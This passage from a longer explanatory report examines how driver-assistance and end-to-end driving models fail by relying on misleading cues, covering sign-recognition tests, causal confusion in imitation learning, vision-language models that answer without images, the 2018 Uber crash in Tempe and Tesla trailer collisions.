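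Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual about a driver-assistance feature, describes such a combination. The feature relies mainly on cameras but is more accurate with the latest map, and it can stop at the end of a T-junction that it knows from the map. Tesla warns that even the newest map leaves out some traffic lights and stop signs. The car may therefore ignore a junction that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the camera, and it "may or may not stop" at temporary stop signs, such as those at roadworks. (Failures at traffic lights are a separate matter, with their own record.)

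The rooftop tests did not cover the use of maps, since no map could contain signs that researchers had put up for an afternoon. For 12 of the 13 brands that offered sign recognition, Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems used anything but cameras. Some manuals do mention maps. Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* explains that the display can take speed limits from the navigation system, and Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* describes using camera data, navigation data or both.

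When a car gets speed limits from both a camera and a map, the software needs a rule for disagreements. According to Volvo's *Road sign information*, the car chooses between the two depending on the situation. If roadworks have lowered a limit from 50 to 30 and the rule favours the map, the car will display 50 even when the camera has read the temporary sign correctly. An outdated map can also make the car display a sign that the road authority has removed.

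Lidar measures distance, so it can separate a sign from whatever stands behind it, and the sign's reflective surface returns laser light strongly. At close range, lidar may also pick out the octagonal outline of a stop sign. It does not detect colour and seldom has the resolution to read a number, so the system still needs the camera or the map for speed limits. The benefit again depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A learned lidar detector can have shortcuts of its own, but a confusing pattern of colours behind the sign would not affect it.

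### Limits that manufacturers list

Manuals mostly list conditions that spoil the image of the sign. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists low sun, darkness, rain, a dirty windscreen, and signs that are faded, bent, distant or partly hidden by trees. Other manufacturers' lists are similar.

Several items concern the sign's position. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* mentions signs that are too high or too low, and Volvo's *Limitations of Road Sign Information* mentions poorly positioned ones. Nissan warns in its 2025 Juke manual about ambiguous signs, for example on construction sites or in adjacent lanes. Toyota also lists signs that the camera detects only briefly, a problem that more frames would solve.

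The Mazda, Toyota, Nissan and Volvo manuals list old or missing map data as a limitation. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists navigation errors and newly opened roads.

Honda's warning about a sign "in a place that makes it hard to find" comes closest to describing background dependence. An older Honda manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Traffic Sign Recognition System*, refers to a sign in "a complicated area". Both phrases could describe visual clutter, an awkward viewing angle or an unfamiliar setting. Manuals give no failure rates and are written partly to warn drivers and limit liability, so readers can't tell from them which of the listed conditions cause many misses.

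### Independent tests of sign reading

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published road tests of three cars in June 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's staff drove a little over 4,500 miles and checked whether each car displayed the right speed limit. The European Union requires such systems to show the right limit for at least 90 percent of the distance in a 250-mile test. Thatcham also counted how often the display was right when the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds.

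| Car | Correct, share of distance | Correct, share of speed limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The BMW was wrong at almost 10 percent of the changes but over less than 2 percent of the distance, so most of its mistakes must have affected short stretches of road. Measuring errors by distance obscures these mistakes, much as averaging over frames obscures signs that a detector misses completely.

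The results don't separate camera errors from map errors. Auto Express attributes the Tesla's errors to weaker map data in the countryside and difficulty with LED signs. Having both sources didn't guarantee accuracy. The MG did worst, although Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, says the ZS Hybrid combines map data with camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary speed limits.

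All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. In Awan (2026), *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out such readings. A simple rule could do that, but it would not help with a sign the system never reads.

Autocar reports that Euro NCAP is introducing test drives of about 1,200 miles through at least three countries, which should expose cars to more varied surroundings. The American IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) instead uses standard signs at a standard height beside a straight, closed track in good daylight. Those conditions make cars easy to compare but keep the background constant.

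## Driving models that learn the wrong cue for braking

A car that recognises a stop sign still has to brake for it. An end-to-end driving model also learns when to brake from examples, and it can learn to brake for the wrong reason. The misleading cue is often the car's own recent motion rather than the scenery. A car that is slowing down will probably keep slowing down, so its recent motion helps predict what a human driver will do next, even though it isn't why the driver began to brake.

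### The brake light on the dashboard

Many of these models start with imitation learning. Engineers record what a good driver saw and did, then train the model to choose the same actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the model's numbers θ to minimise

Σ loss(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

where oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is what the driver did at that moment and π(oᵢ; θ) is what the model would do. Anything in the observation that helps predict the action can lower the sum, whether or not it influenced the driver.

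*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imagined models trained to copy a human driver. Both receive the view through the windscreen, but the first model's input also includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both achieve a low training loss. On the road, the second model brakes for a pedestrian, while the first brakes only if the light is already on. The first model has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause, an error now usually called causal confusion.

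An invented example shows why training would favour the light. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. In a minute of driving with one three-second spell of braking, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it is right in 99.7 percent of the 600 frames. A rule based on pedestrians could easily score lower, because they are sometimes half-hidden and drivers react to them at different distances. But the rule based on the light fails in the frame where braking has to start. When the model drives, the light is off, so the model does not brake and the light never comes on.

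### Adding a cue on purpose

De Haan and colleagues used the two cars only as an illustration and ran their experiments on simpler tasks, including a car that must climb out of a valley, a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a marker showing the expert's previous action. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back for testing. When the networks had to act for themselves, those with the marker needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the marker predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the one without it, but played worse.

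The marker was hard to distinguish from a real cause. In the valley task, it shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. Once the previous state and action were known, all three added less than 0.03 bits, so analyzing the recordings this way could not identify the causes.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a model the car's past positions improved its predictions on driving data held back from training, but the car had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely, but the direction of the effect matches the other experiments.

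To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the task, and kept the one that performed best. In the valley and robot tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method would be harder to apply to a car, where trial runs with the wrong subset could be dangerous.

### A stopped car that stays stopped

A car's speed can mislead a driving model in the same way as the brake light. The model needs to know the speed to decide whether to accelerate, but a car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames and moves off only once. If it waits 30 seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the rule "stay stopped if the speed is zero" is right in 299 frames out of 300. A model that learns this rule may stop correctly and then never restart. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia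 problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

They trained models in the CARLA simulator to imitate a program that drove well because it had access to the simulator's full state. The table compares training on 10 and 100 hours of this driving, all from one town. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
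|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather, no traffic | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

Cars can run out of time for other reasons, but a separate count of cars that stood still without using the throttle also rose with more data. Models that differed only in their random starting point drove quite differently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the trend.

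The extra 90 hours added many more examples of waiting but little that was new. They helped in the familiar town, where the share of traffic lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47 to 27 percent. In the new town and weather, that share rose from 64 to 78 percent.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to pick up visual cues related to speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

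### Hiding the past

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, describes a driving model that receives a top-down drawing of the scene, including a trail of the car's past positions. In the training data, the trail shows a human driver already slowing for a stop sign. A model could learn to stop only when it sees that deceleration, and would then never stop when it had to start braking on its own.

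To fix this, the researchers deleted the trail of the car's past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. In some examples, they also shifted the car off its recorded path and drew a path back, so that the model could learn to recover from errors. They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the final version collided 10 percent of the time and the other versions about half the time. All the versions were trained with the trail deletion, so the comparison does not isolate its benefit.

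Bansal and colleagues then ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs in the drawing. The model behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it stopped because of the sign. However, the signs came from a map, so the model did not have to recognise them in a camera image.

The same study shows that a worse driving model can score better on a test. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recorded moment, and researchers measure how far the plan is from the path the human drove. The plan does not change the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plan, which affects what the model observes next. On 10,000 recorded examples, the plain imitation version of ChauffeurNet stayed closer to the human paths than the final version did, although the final version drove far better in closed-loop tests.

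An open-loop test hides causal confusion because the human driver in the recording supplies the cue. The human has often begun to brake by the time the model plans its path to the stop sign. Testing on held-out recordings does not help, because the human supplies the cue in those too.

### Good scores with no picture

A driving model can score well on open-loop tests without camera input. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera images and tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The network received only the car's velocity, acceleration, turning information and a command such as "turn left". Its plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a camera-based model that also received the car's own state.

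They also ran VAD with altered inputs.

| Input | Average distance from human path | Plans that hit another road user or obstacle | Plans that crossed the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Where a car will be in three seconds depends heavily on its speed, so even a good model would plan the wrong distance if given the wrong speed. The large errors with a false speed are therefore not a fault in themselves. The blank images are more revealing, because VAD's plans still looked good on average even though it could no longer detect anything. But the collision rate rose by almost two thirds, so VAD had been making some use of the cameras that the average doesn't show.

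The data is part of the explanation, because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9 percent of nuScenes, and continuing at the current speed is usually right. Li and colleagues proposed the kerb measure to expose plans that leave the road, and the network without cameras did worse than VAD on it. However, a car that plans to stand still can also score well on this measure, because it rarely crosses a kerb. Some newer papers, including *VLGA* (2026), report testing the same model once with the car's true state and once with the model's own estimate of it.

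### Steering towards route points

A model can also rely too heavily on its directions. Many models trained in CARLA receive a series of points, about 30 metres apart, that mark the route along the centre of the lane. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared these points with plain commands such as "turn right". The car completed 56 percent of its route on average when given commands, compared with 84 percent when given route points, which also kept it from ever straying far from the route.

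The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes and found that the models planned a path straight towards the nearest point. This corrects small steering errors if the point is close. If the point is beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner into the opposite lane. In one such case, the model's sketch of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path did not follow the road.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced a step that averaged image features over the whole scene with one that preserved their locations. Route completion rose to 93 percent, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding views from a shifted and rotated camera to the training data cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

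They also found that some braking came from uncertainty. Near a green light that might turn red, the training examples include both driving on and stopping, and the model planned a speed in between. When a version of the model chose the single most likely speed instead, it lost this accidental caution, and collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Using a weighted average of the possible speeds lowered the rate to 0.83.

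### Answers that survive without the image

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in words, seem to offer a way to check a driving model's reasons. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models' answers depend on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and answers. They tested twelve models with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, such as by fog, blur or a failed camera, and with a black image that left only the text of the question.

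The table shows the accuracy of some of the models on multiple-choice questions about what an object is doing. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3 percent with clean images, and their accuracy dropped markedly when the images were damaged. The accuracy of most of the models changed little, but the test with a black image indicates that this was not robustness.

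Models can do better than chance without a picture because the questions contain clues, such as which camera recorded the object and where it was in the frame. Models can also guess common answers. In the driving data behind the benchmark, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 percent of questions about the car's next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" for every kind of damaged image. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, so the scores do not rank the models fairly.

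These models are now old, and newer ones depend more on the image. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL lost 11 to 17 points without the image, while an older LLaVA model's score hardly changed. The three newer models lost only 1 to 4 points with a blurred image. They may use the broad layout of a scene more than its details, which would be a weakness with small signs and distant lights. But *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six open-source models still made confident driving decisions with no image.

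A model that answers questions well may still drive badly, and vice versa. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether adding language improves driving through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts in the text.

### An obstacle that the model registers but does not brake for

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated failing to perceive an obstacle from failing to act on it. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in 144 simulated scenes, and 58.1 percent of the planned paths ran into them.

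The model had detected the obstacles, since a simple classifier using its internal image features could almost perfectly tell scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one. Yet its planned path entered the obstacle's space in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. Many of these plans included braking, but too little or too late.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time on recordings of real driving to find out what controlled the plans. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The cameras had much more influence on steering. The written reasoning had very little effect on speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed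 by only 0.41 metres.

The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes. The scenes' synthetic appearance may have weakened the model's response, but the model was able to brake. Without retraining it, the researchers added a penalty during path generation for entering the obstacle's space, and there were no collisions in any of the scenes. The penalty relied on the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate.

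Unlike a detector that depends on the background, a planner that relies on the car's recent motion can fail on an ordinary street even when the system has detected the obstacle. A counterfactual replay with a new background might not change the planner's output, so engineers would also have to vary the car's recent motion or remove the obstacle.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited a pedestrian out of each real image and compared the plans that six released models, including Alpamayo-1.5, made with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the person was about to be. With the pedestrian restored, the plan clearly changed to avoid them in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9 percent.

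The recorded car was usually standing still, so the researchers created most of these cases by giving the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. The mismatch between speed and images may have affected the plans, but at the true speeds the models avoided the pedestrian in one of 53 cases. The test was open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds, so a model might still have reacted later.

Some of the six models looked safe for another reason. DiffusionDrive typically planned to cover half the distance the human drove, which keeps a car away from pedestrians whether or not it responds to them. A score that counts only collisions would reward such short plans. Ordinary recordings also contain few emergencies, because human drivers avoid them. When Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, mostly a car parked at the kerb, only 2.5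 percent of its plans ran into the object.

### Training on the model's own driving

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the results of its own actions. In DAgger, an older method, an expert labels the situations that the model's driving leads to with the correct action. For the imagined car with the brake light, these would include a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, labeled "brake", which is the example that human driving lacks. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with rewards and penalties. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes a third approach, which lets the model drift off course in simulation and trains it to return to the recorded path.

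De Haan and colleagues found early evidence that such training can prevent causal confusion. They tested a method that compares the learner's own runs with the expert's, and the marker did not significantly affect its progress on the robot task. However, the method needed about 1,500 runs and never learned to play the Atari games. Ordinary imitation remains vulnerable to causal confusion. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites Diffusion Planner, a recent model that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when given more information about the car's own state.

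Recent closed-loop training has reduced collisions in simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in generated scenes substantially improved an end-to-end model's collision rate, scenario completion rate and time to collision. *Lao Siji* (2026) applies the idea to openpilot, a released driver-assistance system. Some of its training examples come from the model's own simulated drives. In these examples, the model has no correct path to copy and is only penalized for leaving the road or hitting other road users.

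Fewer collisions do not prove that a model has stopped using the wrong cue, since it could also become safer by driving more slowly. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning also does not guarantee robustness to poor images. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows scenes in which a model trained this way planned well when the image was clean but planned a path that led to a collision when the image was corrupted. The researchers selected scenes where this happened, so the examples do not indicate how common the failure is.

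Each of the other remedies addresses a particular cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that none of them has been shown to work on another version of the problem, and that having an expert label the model's own driving is a general remedy but an expensive one. Simulation is cheaper, but it can correct a bad cue only if the simulated drives include situations where following it causes trouble.

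## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

As well as learning wrong cues from recorded examples, a driving system can contain mistaken expectations that engineers wrote into its software. Such expectations contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

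The fullest accounts are two reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report, and *Vehicle Automation Report* concentrates on the software.

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. The car was traveling at about 45 mph on a route that Uber had mapped. The system did all the driving, but an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

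### From a label to a predicted path

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined the object's goal, meaning what an object of that type would typically do next. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of following the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

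The software predicted an object's path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier history and treated the object as new. The table shows what the car's log recorded for Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
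| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
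| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. Even then, it had not predicted that she would cross. It predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane, and this put her in the car's way only because she had already walked into that lane. (The NTSB's preliminary figures, listed in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, were about 6 seconds for the first detection and 1.3 seconds for the emergency.)

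### What the lost history could have shown

Herzberg's movement was simple enough to predict without knowing what she was. She was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation when radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from that kerb according to the NTSB's road measurements. So she had covered roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the log, she was partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds.

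The software could not make this calculation reliably because it kept discarding the earlier positions. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that the software therefore could not use any rule of the form "whatever this is, we are going to hit it". He thought a decent hazard analysis would have caught the problem.

But keeping the history might not have been enough. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to a second of continuous history. In that time Herzberg walked about 6 feet sideways, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal attached to the label than to her observed movement.

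### Delayed and limited braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, the software did not brake for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression, and intended it to give the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

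After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, with about 22 metres and 1.2 seconds left before impact. Stopping in that distance takes steady braking at 8.4 m/s², which is above the limit of 7 m/s². At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even that limit. If the car had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that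 Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have done much better than Uber's system, which switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

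Slowing the car would have given the pedestrian time to walk clear. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed only another 2.1 feet. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research tested the same car model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

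Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a false alarm. Ladkin accepts that braking when a human would not can cause rear-end collisions. But a car that suppresses braking needs some other way to respond to real emergencies, and Uber relied on one person to notice the danger without an alert.

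### "A consideration for jaywalking pedestrians"

The NTSB found that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which here means people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under the prediction rules the NTSB described, the software gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, so it did not start by assuming that the person might cross. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

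Many readers read a stronger claim into the finding. McCausland (2019) quoted another NTSB document, according to which the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* repeated this. *Blind Spot*, a popular account, went further and described nearness to a crosswalk as a feature the model used to classify pedestrians. If that were right, Tempe would be close to a textbook case of background dependence, because the model would have failed to recognise a person because of where she was.

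The final report mostly supports the weaker reading. In its analysis, the NTSB writes that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The rule about predicting a crossing from movement also supports this reading, since it would have no purpose if the software could never label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The record is not completely consistent, though. Both NTSB reports also include a sentence saying that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Neither explains how the lack of a crosswalk could have affected the label, or lists the information the classifier used. In its analysis, the NTSB instead attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty any such system has in identifying objects. Herzberg may have been hard to classify because a person walking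 beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

The crosswalk rule may not have affected the predictions, because it applied to pedestrians and the software never labelled Herzberg as one. The software's expectation that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes demonstrably led to wrong predictions.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

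The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. The operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to Visual Expert, a website on human factors.

The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash because it had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

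In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. Its self-driving division had no safety manager for operations and no formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Uber said it regretted the crash and had made critical safety improvements (Fortune, 2019).

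Visual Expert objects that the contributing factors leave out the driving system, which took more than four seconds to register the danger, but the NTSB's numbered findings do criticise the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path, as well as its braking rules. The NTSB treated such faults as normal in an experimental system and concentrated on why nothing else made up for them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Because the NTSB wrote its statement of probable cause to explain why nothing compensated for the software's faults, the statement can't be used to determine whether the software depended on the background.

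### Applying the four questions

The system detected Herzberg in time and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The failure began with this misclassification and continued in the path prediction and the braking rules.

Whether the car had an adequate image of her depends on the sensor. In the car's video recordings, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Lidar and radar do not need street lighting, and the log lists them as the source of all the labels.

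A later test by Uber suggests that the sensor data were good enough to detect Herzberg in time. According to the NTSB, Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross. Uber stated that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. The test was not independent. The new software also differed in several ways, so the result does not show which change made the difference.

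Herzberg's surroundings were unusual by some measures. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and a later 24-hour count recorded only 66 pedestrians along that stretch of road, compared with an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. But the central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. The location was unusual mainly in relation to the software's rules. Nobody outside Uber knows how often such crossings appeared in the data that trained its classifier.

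It is unknown whether ordinary surroundings would have changed the result. Uber tested changed software on the same scene, but answering this question would require a replay with the original software and Herzberg moved to a crosswalk. The NTSB describes no such replay. If the labels still switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, the software would still not have applied its crosswalk rule for pedestrians, and the car would probably have made the same wrong predictions. If the software labelled her a pedestrian at the crosswalk, that would show that her surroundings had affected the label, though engineers would still have to find out whether the cause was a learned cue or a written rule.

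### Was it a context failure?

The rules can reasonably be counted as a case of spurious correlation because they had the same weakness as a learned shortcut. They relied on something that is usually true and failed when it was not. Most bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it, but a rule that is right about nearly everyone on the road can still be wrong about many of the people most likely to be killed. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the final report that more than 70 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

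The crash is not evidence that a camera model had learned to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks. No published evidence shows that the road, the darkness or the missing crosswalk changed the label the system gave Herzberg, as background dependence would require. The label also kept changing while she crossed the same stretch of road, which suggests that she was hard to classify more than that the scene had a fixed effect. "Context failure" is a fair description of the path prediction, but the assumptions known to have mattered were in rules that people had designed.

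After the crash, Uber changed the rules so that the system could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed. If the system had learned to depend on crosswalks, the repair would probably have required retraining instead. Neither rule change would stop a classifier from switching labels, but keeping the history makes the switching less dangerous, because the car can predict where an object is going before the classifier settles on a label.

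## Tesla collisions with trailers and in glare, fog and dust

Uber's software detected the pedestrian it hit, but in two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, the car either did not detect the trailer crossing in front of it or did not detect it consistently. Tesla first blamed the 2016 crash on a white trailer against a bright sky, but investigators found that the system was not designed to respond to crossing traffic. US regulators are also investigating later Tesla crashes in which glare, fog or dust obscured the cameras' view. In both groups of crashes, other explanations are better supported than background dependence, although the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

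### The white trailer at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east on a highway near Williston in a Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance product that steers within a lane, holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

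Tesla wrote in a blog post quoted by The Next Web (2016) that neither the driver nor Autopilot saw the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The longer quotation in Shelley's *Death in Tesla using autopilot function* (2016) also mentions the trailer's height and its position across the road, but only to explain why the car went underneath. Robohub's *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* (2016) treated the low contrast and the unusual crossing truck as separate difficulties.

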